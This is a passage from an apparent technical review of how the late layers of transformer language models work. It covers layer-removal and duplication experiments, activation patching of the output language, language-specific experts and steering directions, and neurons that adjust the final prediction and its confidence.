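change in layer l  =  ‖uₗ − ūₗ‖ / ‖uₗ‖
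```

Here ūₗ is the update that layer *l* makes when an earlier layer is missing. The recorded value is the largest change over all tokens and prompts, to catch any dependence that appears at only a few tokens.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly changed the updates made by later layers. Skipping one in the second half changed those updates much less, but changed the model's output probabilities about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The paper concludes that the late layers do important work but mostly do not build on one another.

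To separate effects on the token being predicted from effects on later tokens, they then skipped a layer only up to some position in the text and measured the effects beyond that position. Except for a few layers at the very top, layers in the second half now had hardly any effect on later layers' updates or on the predictions. This matched the logit lens, whose predictions began to converge on the final ones at about the depth where the effects on later tokens faded.

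Some of this decline is inevitable, because fewer attention sublayers remain above a late layer. But layer 45 of an 80-layer model still has 34 layers above it, so that does not explain why the effect drops so sharply near the middle. The sharp drop is good causal evidence that the second half of Llama 3.1 70B works mainly on the current prediction.

Late layers can still affect the rest of a generated text through the words the model chooses, but these experiments kept the text fixed.

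Csordás and colleagues' finding that late layers matter seems to conflict with Lad and colleagues' finding that a model can usually work without one. The results may differ because Lad and colleagues averaged over a million tokens, while Csordás and colleagues took the maximum over ten maths problems. A layer that leaves most predictions unchanged but completely changes a few would have a low average effect but a high maximum.

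The pattern is weaker in the Qwen 3 models. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers mostly do not build on each other's results from previous tokens. The model starts to combine information across tokens only around layer 40, and a single layer seems to do much of the combining. The last layers still have little effect on later predictions, but defining them as the second half of the model would include layer 40.

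### Whether harder problems use more layers

If a model solves a problem in steps, each step that needs the result of the previous one has to happen in a later layer. Harder problems should then make more use of late layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a "depth score", the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect *e*:

```
depth score  =  (1·e₁ + 2·e₂ + … + L·e_L) / (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_L)
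```

They computed the score for maths problems at each difficulty level of the MATH dataset and for MQuAKE questions that require chaining a known number of facts. With 20 examples per level, the score did not rise with difficulty in either dataset.

In another test, they replaced one token's state at one layer with an uninformative average to find out up to which layer the model needed that token. In simple sums, Llama needed all the numbers until about the middle of the stack, and it didn't need the numbers for later steps any longer than the others. They infer that the model uses the same amount of depth for every problem instead of composing intermediate results.

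However, the depth score measures only effects on later tokens. If a model used extra late layers to work out the next token of a hard answer, and no later token needed their result, the score would not count them. The score therefore shows that harder problems do not shift the preparation of later tokens to later layers, which is narrower than the claim that harder problems use no more depth.

Curth and colleagues argue that earlier studies defined difficulty loosely and averaged over too many tokens to detect a change. To control difficulty more tightly, they use stories in which a model has to combine 2 to 10 family relationships into one, and the answer is always a single token.

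In most of the smaller models, the correct answer began to rise in the logit lens at the same layer for all story lengths. In the larger ones, such as Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-Reasoning, it began to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. This suggests that larger models need more layers for harder problems.

Activation patching showed that in longer stories, information about a relationship moved from its own token to other tokens at an earlier layer. The models therefore spread the work over more layers partly by starting sooner, not only by using otherwise unused layers near the top. On the simplest stories, the final token also began to receive the information at an earlier layer, but this did not hold for stories with more varied relationships. Curth and colleagues call the evidence from these pretrained models limited.

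Fine-tuning all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories made the effect clearer, with answers to longer stories emerging later in the network. But these models lost their general ability to predict text and did worse on stories longer than those in training. Models fine-tuned with a lighter method that adjusted only the attention weights kept that ability and coped with longer stories. The logit lens showed little sign that these models adapted their depth, but patching showed that they too spread the computation over more layers for longer stories. The need to remain good at predicting ordinary text may therefore limit how freely a model can use its layers.

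Csordás and colleagues also found that small models they trained from scratch on arithmetic used more layers for later steps of a calculation, though they judged this by eye from a few examples. The transformer architecture therefore does not force a fixed depth, which may instead result from training on general text.

Kim and Lim address a related question, which is whether layers depend on each other at all. For two adjacent layers *i* and *j*, they compare the update that *j* makes after *i* has acted with the update it would make without *i*:

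```
coordination  =  ‖gⱼ(h + gᵢ(h)) − gⱼ(h)‖ / ‖gⱼ(h + gᵢ(h))‖
```

Here g(h) is the update a layer makes when it receives the state h. For neighbouring layers, this is the same ratio Csordás and colleagues used, except that Kim and Lim average over tokens instead of taking the maximum. Kim and Lim also extend it to groups of up to six layers by subtracting whatever smaller groups can explain.

They followed seven models from the Pythia, OLMo and Amber families through training. Coordination between pairs rose from 0.30–0.43 at the earliest checkpoints to 0.52–0.80 at the end. For groups of six, it rose from 0.02–0.07 to 0.37–1.40. Layers therefore come to depend more on one another during training, which is evidence against describing the whole stack as a series of independent adjustments.

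In five of the seven models that Kim and Lim tested, the adjacent pair of layers with the highest coordination was near the end of the network, for example layers 29 and 30 of 32 in Amber-7B. This conflicts with a general claim that late layers work independently, although the claim may still be true of Llama 3.1 70B, which is ten times larger than any of the seven.

To test whether the dependence matters, they subtracted it from the stream. For a pair of layers, this amounts to running both on the same input instead of one after the other:

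```
h + gᵢ(h) + gⱼ(h + gᵢ(h))   →   h + gᵢ(h) + gⱼ(h)
```

Perplexity rose by a factor of 2.3 in Amber-7B and 6.6 to 14.5 in the Pythia models, always more than after a random change of the same length. But each model has only one reported figure, so the damage could come mostly from early layers. This is plausible because Lad and colleagues found that neighbouring layers in the middle can often be swapped.

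Kim and Lim did not vary the difficulty of the text, so their results do not contradict the flat depth scores. A model can rely on long chains of dependent layers and still use the same chain for every problem.

### Running layers twice

Ng's work, which led to the three-phase account in *Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?*, began with repeating layers rather than removing them. In 2024, Ng duplicated a block of seven middle layers in a version of Qwen2-72B, so that the model ran through the block twice. Ng didn't change any weights, but the model reached first place on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard.

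The model card for *RYS XLarge* gives the changes by benchmark:

| Benchmark | What it mainly tests | Change |
|---|---|---|
| MuSR | multi-step reasoning about stories | +17.72% |
| MATH, level 5 | hard maths problems | +8.16% |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | +2.58% |
| BBH | varied difficult tasks | +2.51% |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and reasoning | +0.31% |
| IFEval | following instructions exactly | −2.05% |

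The largest gains are on tasks that need several steps, as we would expect if the middle layers do the reasoning. According to *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, Ng chose the block using separate maths questions and a test of emotional understanding, so the gains don't come simply from searching for the best leaderboard score. In the forum post *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*, Ng (posting as dnhkng, 2026) describes an improvement on all of the benchmarks, but the IFEval score fell.

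The same post reports that duplicating a single layer does nothing and that duplicating too many makes the model worse. Ng takes this to mean that training forms circuits of about seven layers that work only as a whole.

Duplicating early or late layers, by contrast, "breaks the model". Ng's explanation is that a middle block receives and produces the same kind of state, so it can run again on its own output, while a late block turns abstract states into ones specific to a language or format, which its first layer cannot use. The Sapir-Whorf post gives no scores for the late-layer failures and does not specify which layers were duplicated.

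Any block that leaves the overall distribution of states roughly unchanged should be safe to run twice, whatever it computes, so the explanation also does not require a language-free middle. The late layers that Shao and colleagues call idle should then be among the safest to repeat, since neighbouring states are most alike there. Either Ng's failures involved the last few layers, where updates are large, or the cosine is a poor guide to which layers can run twice.

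Lad and colleagues also repeated late layers, with different results. Repeating blocks of five layers in the second half of a model consistently made its predictions more confident. Repeating blocks around 80% to 90% of the way through the model also improved benchmark performance. The results they show for this are from Qwen models on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a text.

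The two interventions differ in the order of the layers:

```
Ng:                   5  6  7  5  6  7
Lad and colleagues:   5  5  6  6  7  7
```

In Lad and colleagues' version, each layer runs again immediately on its own output, so its second input differs from its first only by that layer's update. In Ng's version, layer 5 receives a state that layers 6 and 7 have also changed. If each late layer moves the state a little further towards the output, repeating layers one by one could strengthen the prediction, and repeating the whole block could disrupt it. Running both orders on the same late layers of the same model would test this.

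### Why the damage can mislead

All of these tests give layers inputs they never received in training, which can add to the damage. In Amber-7B, removing layers 27 and 28 raised perplexity to 55.7, but removing layer 29 as well brought it down to 32.1. If the damage came only from losing the work of the missing layers, removing one more would not have helped. Layer 29 probably does harm when it receives a state that the two layers before it have not prepared. Similarly, removing layers 1 to 3 of Pythia-6.9B raised perplexity to 4,859, but removing layers 1 to 4 raised it only to 785.

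Skipping a layer also changes the length of the hidden-state vector, which changes how far every later update turns it. Some of the damage may therefore come from this change in length rather than from losing the information that the layer wrote.

The damage from deleting a layer can also understate the layer's importance. If two layers write the same feature and one copy is enough, deleting either layer alone has no effect, but deleting both removes the feature. Testing layers one at a time would therefore make both look unimportant. Lad and colleagues suggest that overlapping pathways and self-repair, in which later layers correct for a missing one, explain much of the robustness they found.

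Csordás and colleagues partly avoided this problem in one experiment by removing a layer's update from the input of one later layer at a time, without letting the change spread further. They found a few pairs of layers with strong direct links, some of them far apart. The method shows which later layers respond to an earlier layer's output, but not whether that response affects the final answer.

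How much the late layers seem to matter also depends on the task. Csordás and colleagues point out that much of the computation in late layers may go toward matching the exact probabilities of possible next tokens. Perplexity depends on these probabilities, but most benchmarks depend only on which token is most likely. MMLU requires even less, because the model only has to choose one of four letters. A pruned model may therefore still do well on MMLU after losing some of its ability to put an answer into words.

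## Testing whether late layers choose the language of the output

To test whether late layers determine the output language, researchers change the language information inside a model and check whether the output has the same content in another language. Deleting a late layer can make the model's text worse, but the damage does not show what the layer contributed.

### Copying one translation into another

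Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, did this with activation patching in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. In their example, one prompt shows five German words with their Italian translations, followed by the German word for "book" and an opening quotation mark, so the model should continue with "libro". A second prompt asks in the same way for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". They ran both prompts, copied the last token's hidden state from the first run into the second after one layer, and let the remaining layers finish. Repeating this at every layer, for 200 pairs of prompts, gave three typical results:

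| Layer of the copied state | Typical output | What the copied state supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese | neither language nor concept |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian | the language only |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian | both |

The middle row shows that by layer 12 the last token already encodes that the output should be in Italian, but not yet which concept to express. Later layers get the concept from the French word. Layer 12 is only 38% of the way through the model, earlier than the layers most studies call late.

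The last row covers 15 layers, all with the same result. The output would be "libro" whether layer 18 or layer 30 turned the concept into an Italian word. Copying a whole state therefore shows when information has arrived at the last token, but not when the model turns it into a word.

Dumas and colleagues also replaced the states of the word to be translated, rather than those of the last token. From a chosen layer upwards, they overwrote the states of the French word for "lemon" with those of the German word for "book", taken from a prompt that asked for Italian. When they started at layer 15 or lower, the model wrote "book" in Chinese. The copied states must therefore have carried the concept in a form that the model could still express in Chinese, and the model must have turned it into a Chinese word later, at the last token. This is good evidence that the upper half of the model contains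 a step from concept to word.

They then averaged the states for one concept over five prompts with different input and output languages. If each language had its own version of the concept, the average should have represented the concept poorly. Instead, the correct Chinese word became more likely than with a single prompt, and the same happened in five other models. Averaging over prompts that all used the same two languages did not help. This is evidence against separate versions for each input language, but averaging could also help if the model first converted every word into an English-based representation.

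### An English switch, then content, then other languages

Shenbin Qian and Yves Scherrer extended the method to whole sentences in *Language Defaults Before Content*. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the last prompt token's state from the good run into the bad one. Of their 22 pairs of directions, seven share a target language, so copying can improve only the content. Nine share only the source language, and six differ in both. The main model was Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers.

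A copied state could help because it contains the sentence's content or because it contains the language to write in. To separate the two, Qian and Scherrer used four kinds of donor:

- **Matched**: the state from the good run on the same sentence.
- **Shuffled**: the state from a good run on a different sentence.
- **Mean**: the average state over all the good runs.
- **Mean difference**: the average good state minus the average bad state, added to the existing state instead of replacing it.

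Only the matched donor contains the content of the sentence in question, so an effect that all four produce equally must come from something else. In six pairs, the good run translated into English and the bad run into another language. The table shows how much closer the output came to the correct English translation, in points of chrF++, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap in characters and words:

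| Donor | Copied at layer 15 | Copied at layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Shuffled | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Mean | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Mean difference | 6.7 | 29.4 |

All four donors switched the output to English at about the same layer, and 68% to 94% of the outputs were in English, depending on the pair. One layer later, the matched donor began to outscore the shuffled one, 36.1 to 31.8. In the pairs with the same target language, the gap grew from 0.4 points at layer 16 to 4.4 at layer 17.

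The jump was even clearer on a four-option reading-comprehension test. With the matched donor, accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while with the shuffled and mean donors it stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. However, the "content" in this test is only the letter of the right answer.

Most targets other than English took over only around layers 22 to 24, and less often. At best, 44% of outputs switched from Khmer to Chinese and 42% from Khmer to Hindi, but only 12% from Norwegian to Swedish and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian. Qian and Scherrer conclude that the model first defaults to English, then receives the content, and settles on the specific target language last. They found the same order in two other models:

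| First layer with the effect | Gemma 3 4B (34 layers) | Qwen3.5 9B (32 layers) | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Specific target language | 24 | 28 | 24 |
| Matched donor's lead when content appears | 4.4 points | 3.6 points | 2.1 points |

In Llama, the switch to English built up gradually over layers 10 to 13, and the matched donor was slightly ahead by then, so the first two stages are harder to separate.

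The evidence for the last stage is weaker than it looks in the table. The layer numbers in that row come from the Norwegian–Swedish and Ukrainian–Russian pairs, where copying rarely changed the language. In Gemma, copying changed the language of at most about 18 of 148 sentences and 12 of 151. The Khmer pairs and the late rise of Cyrillic and Chinese characters in the logit lens are better evidence.

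The design may also hide successful switches between closely related languages. Qian and Scherrer changed one token's state, and only while the model generated the first token of its answer. Norwegian and Swedish sentences often start with the same word, such as "Det", so the first token may be the same in both. The prompt still names the original language and contains five translations into it, and the model can use this information when it generates later tokens.

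An English default is also only one interpretation of the early switch. The donor prompts in the six pairs explicitly ask for English, so their states may contain that request. The logit lens is better evidence for a default, because it showed English function words in intermediate layers during translation into Norwegian. However, the early group includes well-resourced Latin-script languages generally, and the donor's target in one of the pairs is German. The early signal may therefore favour common Latin-script languages, not English alone.

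### Sparse features that do not change the language

Qian and Scherrer also tested whether a few features from a sparse autoencoder could produce the switch to English in Gemma. Fifty features reproduced 80% of the difference between the average good and bad states at layer 13, but only 48% at layer 15 and 54% at layer 16, where the switch happens, and 76% at layer 17. Adding or removing selected language features produced English in at most 5% of outputs, while the matched, mean and mean-difference donors produced it in 76% to 97%.

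50 features could reproduce 91% to 95% of the difference between Norwegian and Swedish and between Ukrainian and Russian at layers 24 and 25, but changing these features did not switch the language either. Qian and Scherrer conclude that being easy to express in a few features is neither necessary nor sufficient for a language distinction to control the output.

The English result supports the second half of that conclusion. The first half is less certain. In the related-language pairs, even the complete matched state switched only 6% to 7% of outputs, compared with 0% to 3% without any change, so a few of its features could hardly have switched more. The results from the other two models are inconclusive because their autoencoders reproduced the hidden states too poorly.

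### Whether the language or the content comes first

Dumas and colleagues found that the output language appears before the concept, whereas Qian and Scherrer found that the specific target language appears after the content. Both studies used translation and copied the last token's state, so neither the task nor the patched position explains the difference. In both, the content appeared midway through the layers, at about layer 16 of 32 and layer 17 of 34.

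A more likely reason is the language Dumas and colleagues copied. In their main experiment, Italian replaced Chinese. Italian is a well-resourced language in Latin script, and languages of that kind took over early in Gemma too. The late stage in Gemma applies to donor languages such as Chinese, Hindi and Swedish. The two studies are therefore compatible, but one uses "output language" to mean a broad switch to a common Latin-script language, and the other uses it to mean the choice of any particular target. Copying Chinese into an Italian prompt in the same models would test this explanation.

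A third study, *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024), appears to reverse the order again. It used factual statements, with English as the donor language. Suppose the donor is "France's capital is" and the receiving sentence is "El idioma oficial de Francia es" ("The official language of France is"). In two multilingual models, EuroLLM and XGLM, copying the donor's last-token state into the receiving sentence at some middle layers often produced the capital, but in Spanish. At those layers, the state contained the question being asked but not yet the language of the answer.

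At higher layers, the copied state carried the output language, English, as well as the question, but the model still took the country from the receiving sentence. The state contained the answer itself only at still higher layers.

Dumas and colleagues describe this as the opposite of their own result, but the disagreement is mostly about what counts as content. Every prompt in their experiment asked the same question, how to translate a word, so they could not see when information about the question arrived. Both they and Fierro and colleagues found that the language arrived before the answer. In mT5, which has a separate encoder and decoder, the question and the language arrived at about the same layers, so the order also depends on the architecture.

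### Operation, operand and language in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The patching experiments show when the language reaches the last token, but not how the model uses it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced its MLP neurons with a more interpretable set of 30 million features and mapped how these influenced one another. They asked the model, in English, French and Chinese, for the opposite of "small".

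In their account, features shared by all three languages represent "small" and the idea of an opposite, and together lead to the concept "large". Separate features track the language of the text and help to select the right word for "large". They tested the account by changing one part at a time:

| Part changed | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operation: antonym to synonym | middle layers, last token | a synonym of "small" in the original language |
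| Operand: "small" to "hot" | early features, at the word "small" | the opposite of "hot" in the original language |
| Language | first few layers, last token | the same answer in the new language |

The replacement features for the operation and the operand came from English prompts but worked in all three languages. So the model can combine operation, operand and language freely, at least in this example. The language edit is strong evidence that late layers don't choose the language from scratch, since a change in the first few layers was enough to determine it.

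Later layers still have to apply that choice. Lindsey and colleagues compared the features active on paragraphs and on their translations, and found high overlap in the middle layers and low overlap at both ends, as the three-phase hypothesis predicts. They also found that English needs less conversion. The shared features for "large" directly favour English words, whereas other languages rely more on features specific to one word in one language. If this is typical, the late layers do the least conversion for English, the most common language in many models' training data.

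These are selected cases, as the method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The swap from antonym to synonym also required six times the normal activation, so it shows what the features can do when strongly amplified, but not exactly what they do in ordinary text.

### Switching off language-specific experts

In some models, researchers can remove the parts used mostly for one language. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. In *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) identified experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B that were used mainly for one language. They stopped the router from choosing these experts in the early, middle or late layers, and had the model solve maths problems in eight languages.

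Blocking a language's own experts in the late layers had these effects:

| Language of the problem | Correct answers | Responses in the right language |
|---|---|---|
| French | 86.4% → 88.0% | 88.0% → 3.6% |
| German | 88.8% → 90.4% | 86.0% → 12.4% |
| Bengali | 84.8% → 72.4% | 97.6% → 24.8% |
| Swahili | 54.8% → 20.4% | 90.8% → 85.6% |
| English | 92.8% → 94.4% | 98.8% → 98.8% |
| Average of all eight | 84.5% → 78.4% | 90.9% → 56.9% |

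The French and German results are the clearest evidence that late components control output language. The model solved the problems as well as before but almost never stayed in the right language. Since French, German and English share a script, script alone can't explain the effect. Language consistency also fell sharply when the model only had to repeat a text in its original language.

Swahili shows nearly the reverse, with far fewer correct answers but little change in language. The model evidently needs Swahili's late experts to solve the problem or to express the solution correctly. The good French scores do not rule out that late layers contribute to the calculation, because all the shared experts were still available and the model could continue in another language.

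Blocking the early experts lowered average accuracy to 73.1% but left language consistency at 92.0%. These experts seem to matter for understanding the question, as Chen and colleagues also found in a separate comprehension test. Blocking middle-layer experts changed little, but this is weak evidence that middle layers ignore language, because there were far fewer language-specific experts to block there.

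As a control, Chen and colleagues blocked experts belonging to other languages, which had almost no effect. We would expect this, since the router seldom uses those experts for the language being tested. A stricter control would block experts that several languages share and that the router uses as often as the tested language's own experts.

### Removing and adding language directions

In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for language-specific features. They kept features that were active on text in one language but not on random sequences of tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, this usually left fewer than five features per language. Removing the top two at a given layer made the model worse at predicting text in that language and hardly affected its predictions in other languages. The damage was generally greatest when the features were removed at later layers.

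English was the exception, with almost no effect at most layers. Wong and colleagues suggest that information about English is spread over many features because it is entangled with general concepts. This may also help explain why Qian and Scherrer could not switch Gemma to English with a few features.

Wong and colleagues could switch Gemma 3 4B to other languages by adding such features at layer 19. This conflicts less with Qian and Scherrer's finding than it seems to, because the experiments differed. Wong and colleagues added the features at every step of generation, with large scaling factors, and used prompts that asked for a translation without naming the target language. Qian and Scherrer changed only a single step and had to overcome a prompt that named a different language.

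Adding features worked best at lower layers than those where removing them hurt most. The search excluded roughly the first 40% of the layers. Wong and colleagues used layer 17 of 26 in Gemma 3 1B, 19 of 34 in Gemma 3 4B, and 18 or 12 of 32 in Llama, depending on the dataset. This difference between adding and removing would make sense if a language signal needs several more layers to take effect, and if later layers can repair an early removal by recovering the language from the text. Neither the best layer for adding features nor the most harmful layer for removing them shows by itself where the model chooses the language.

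Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, compared adding and removing a language direction in Qwen 3.5-2B, which has 24 layers, and Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16. At each layer, a principal component analysis supplied the direction *d* that best separated two languages. The intervention was

```
h  →  h + α Δ d
```

where Δ is the average distance between the two languages along *d*. With α = 1, a typical English state moves to the position of a typical Chinese one along this direction, and with α = 3 it goes three times as far.

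The layers where this worked best in Qwen depended on both the languages and the direction of the switch:

| Switch | Effective layers of 24 |
|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 17–23 |
| Chinese to English | middle layers upwards, with the best examples at 18 and 20 |
| English to Spanish | 5–7 and 17–21 |
| Spanish to English | 12–17 |

In Qwen, steering along the language direction at layer 18 with α = 5 made over 99% of the output characters Chinese, compared with about 3% for a random change of the same length, so the effect depends on the direction of the change and not only on its size. In Llama, the random changes had more effect in the late layers, and steering also worked in early layers, at layers 4 to 6 for Chinese and 4 to 10 for Spanish.

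Steering sometimes switched the output language without preserving the original content. In one example, where the prompt was a statement about diabetes research, Qwen's normal reply discussed the doctor quoted in the statement, but the steered Spanish reply asked what the user wanted to know.

In Qwen, 89% of the characters in the normal output were Chinese. Removing the direction in early or middle layers did not change this, but removing it at the last layer reduced the share to 18%, with most of the output now in English. Srivastav interprets this as the model falling back to English when the Chinese signal is gone.

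If an intervention removes a direction that separates Chinese from English states at the last layer, no later attention or MLP can restore it. That direction likely also raises the logits of Chinese tokens, so removing it directly suppresses Chinese words. This shows that the final state needs information about the output language, which must be true of any model that writes Chinese, but it doesn't show that the last layer chose the language.

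### Language identity, script or word form

The evidence best supports the modest claim that late layers help carry out a choice of language that earlier layers often already contain. The experiments that removed experts and features support this late role. The language edit in Claude 3.5 Haiku and the Italian patches in Llama 2 show that the choice can be present much earlier. It may settle later for Chinese, Hindi and some other target languages, but the evidence for this comes mostly from Gemma and the logit lens.

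Script is only part of the effect. When Gemma switches from Khmer to Chinese, the language and the script both change. Srivastav also measured Chinese by counting Chinese characters, so a fluent Chinese answer written in Latin letters would have counted as a failure. But the French and German experts and the English–Spanish steering show control over language within one script, and the steering experiment in *The Latin Substrate* showed control over script within one language. A model can therefore control language and script at least partly separately.

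Researchers have tested word form much less. Norwegian and Swedish come closest to isolating it, because many of their words differ by only a few letters, but patching worked least well on that pair. There is also some evidence from grammar. In Gemma 2B, a direction that marks singular or plural in English can also switch a Spanish verb between singular and plural, and a small set of neurons in the final MLPs reads that direction. The late layers therefore help choose between forms of a word within one language. This one agreement task supports a broader idea of "putting into words", but it does not show how much of the late layers' work this accounts for.

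### What "mainly" would require

Most of these experiments look for changes in the output language, so they can show that late layers affect it, but not that this is most of what those layers do. The Swahili scores suggest that late layers also do other things. The English results suggest the same, because removing the features most specific to English has little effect, although English features could be spread too widely for this test to find.

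Ordinary English text would be a better test of whether late layers mainly choose the output language, because the context already makes the language clear and a model rarely needs to switch. Researchers would have to vary the wording while holding the meaning fixed, for example with "large" and "big", and vary the meaning while holding the grammar fixed. They would need to separate form from content in code too. Writing the same algorithm in Python and JavaScript resembles translation, but two Python functions that differ only in variable names test word form, and two that differ by one operation test content.

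In mathematics, a test could vary the result and the notation independently, using prompts whose answers are "42", "forty-two", "56" and "fifty-six". If the late layers only express a finished result in some notation, changing the notation there should leave the number the same, and removing the layers' other contributions should not make it wrong. The test would need problems with several steps, because a model might recall a simple product in earlier layers and still need its last layers for a longer calculation.

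To measure the share of the work, researchers could remove the late updates, then restore only the part that carries language, script or word form:

```
share recovered  =  (loss without updates − loss with form restored)
                    / (loss without updates − original loss)
```

A share well above half on varied text would support the word "mainly". But restoring only the content could also recover more than half, because the two parts interact in the final prediction. A convincing test would need to report both shares, and to use separate examples for identifying the two parts and measuring the loss.

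## Neurons and attention heads that adjust the final prediction

Researchers also study late layers by splitting their updates into the contributions of individual neurons and attention heads, and they have traced how a few of these work. Most of this research dates from 2023 and 2024 and used GPT-2 or other small models. Later studies have confirmed only some of the findings in newer models.

### Neurons that promote or suppress groups of tokens

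The output of an MLP sublayer is a sum in which each neuron contributes a fixed output vector, *o*, multiplied by the neuron's current activation, *n*. Near the top of the stack, little stands between this sum and the unembedding. The dot product of a neuron's output vector with a token's unembedding column *w* therefore shows roughly how the neuron changes that token's logit:

```
MLP output                  =  n₁ o₁ + n₂ o₂ + … + constant
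change in logit of token t  ∝  nⱼ (oⱼ · wₜ)
```

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) calculated these effects in five GPT-2 Medium models that differed only in their random seed. "Prediction neurons" raise the logits of a few related tokens and leave most others alone. One raises the logits of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. "Suppression neurons" instead lower the logits of a few related tokens, such as those that contain an opening parenthesis. "Partition neurons" split the whole vocabulary, for example by raising the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowering those of the rest.

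Prediction neurons became more common from about the middle layer onward, but near the last layer suppression neurons abruptly outnumbered them. Gurnee and colleagues saw this pattern in five Pythia models, and Lad and colleagues also found it in 16 models, including Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Prediction neurons were densest about 85% of the way through the layers.

Like the logit lens, the method misses anything not yet in the format of the unembedding, so it may exaggerate the rise. But this doesn't explain the switch to suppression, because the method identifies both kinds of neuron in the same way.

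Suppression neurons are most active when the actual next token is one they suppress, so they probably do more than remove wrong tokens. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons activate when such a token is plausible but not certain, and that the combined effect of many neurons that promote or suppress the same group of tokens is a better-calibrated estimate.

Lad and colleagues tested this idea by training probes on 32 such neurons in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". The best single neurons, which were suppression neurons, did about as well as the model's own top prediction, and groups of prediction neurons did better still. But a probe trained on one yes-or-no question has an easier task than a model choosing from its whole vocabulary. The result also doesn't show that the model combines the neurons as the probes did.

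*Decoding specialised feature neurons in LLMs with the final projection layer* (Davies, 2025) provides some causal evidence from a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Davies found neurons whose weights pointed to words such as "dog" and "California". Holding the "dog" neuron at a fixed value made the chat version of the model always discuss dogs when asked about its favourite animal. The neuron may have much less effect in ordinary text, and the method covers every layer, not only late ones.

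### Neurons that shift the output towards or away from common tokens

When a model has little idea what comes next, a sensible guess is to give each token the probability with which it occurs in text generally. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, looked for neurons that move the output towards or away from this guess. If *p* is a token's overall frequency, the relevant direction in the logits is

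```
vₜ  =  log pₜ − average of log p over the vocabulary
```

For example, suppose a vocabulary has two tokens with frequencies of 90% and 10%. If the model's logits are equal, each token has a probability of 50%. Adding *v* changes the probabilities to 90% and 10%, and adding half of *v* changes them to 75% and 25%.

Stolfo and colleagues worked mainly with Pythia 410M, whose training text is public, so they could count its tokens. They fixed each last-layer neuron at its average activation and measured how the loss changed, then repeated this while holding the logits constant along *v*. Holding them constant made little difference for most neurons, but it removed much of the effect for a few, which they call "token frequency neurons". They also found such neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, where changes along *v* accounted for about 60% of the effect of the strongest ones.

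One of these neurons in Pythia 410M makes common tokens less likely. This moves the output closer to the token frequencies because the model tends to give common tokens more probability than their frequency justifies. In the two-token example, a model that gives the common token 95% has to lower that probability to match the token's frequency of 90%.

In a model trained mostly on English, the most common tokens are mostly English. Token frequency neurons could therefore push the output towards or away from English, and might contribute to the English function words that Qian and Scherrer saw in the middle layers of Gemma. This is speculation, since Stolfo and colleagues did not study multilingual output.

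### Neurons that change confidence without pointing at a token

A neuron can change the prediction even if it has no direct effect on any logit. Suppose the unembedding reads only the first two coordinates of a state, one for each of two tokens, and multiplies them by 10. The state is (3, 4, 0), and a neuron adds 5 to the third coordinate:

```
before:   (3, 4, 0) / 5     =  (0.60, 0.80, 0)       logits 6.0 and 8.0
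after:    (3, 4, 5) / 7.07  =  (0.42, 0.57, 0.71)    logits 4.2 and 5.7
```

The length of the state rises from 5 to 7.07, so the final normalisation multiplies both logits by 0.71. The second token is still the more likely one, but its probability falls from 88% to 80%.

This update only lowers the model's confidence and adds no information about meaning, language or spelling. Yet it is very large by the measures in the earlier sections. It is as long as the state, its cosine with the state is 0, and it turns the state by 45 degrees. Under Csordás and colleagues' reading of a zero cosine, the layer has written a major new feature. Such updates could account for some of the growth in update size in the last few layers.

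Gurnee and colleagues found the first such neuron in the last layer of a GPT-2 Medium model. Its weights were among the largest in the model, yet its direct effect on the logits varied less across tokens than any other neuron's. Raising its activation made the probabilities more even and mostly kept their order. A neuron one layer below had output weights pointing in nearly the opposite direction (a cosine of −0.89) and made the model more confident. They call these neurons "entropy neurons" because entropy measures how evenly probability is spread.

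Stolfo and colleagues found that entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small write almost entirely into about a dozen of the model's 768 dimensions, which have almost no effect on the unembedding's output. To test whether these neurons act through the length of the hidden state, the researchers fixed each neuron at its average activation twice, once with the normalisation factor free to change and once with it frozen. About 80% of the neurons' effect depended on that factor in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, compared with 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma 2B.

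The effect can be large when text repeats. In one experiment, GPT-2 Small processed the same 100 tokens twice, and its predictions became very confident the second time because it could copy. Fixing one entropy neuron's activation at its average over the first copy reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. With repeated phrases in ordinary web text, the reduction was at most 20%. The neuron slightly increased the loss where the model was right, but prevented very large losses where the model was confidently wrong.

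In a stricter test, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, 2025) replaced division by each state's own spread with division by a constant throughout four GPT-2 models, then fine-tuned the models. This should disable entropy neurons, and it did. The loss rose by only 0.03 to 0.10 on text with familiar tokens, so either these neurons matter little on average or the models learned to compensate during fine-tuning.

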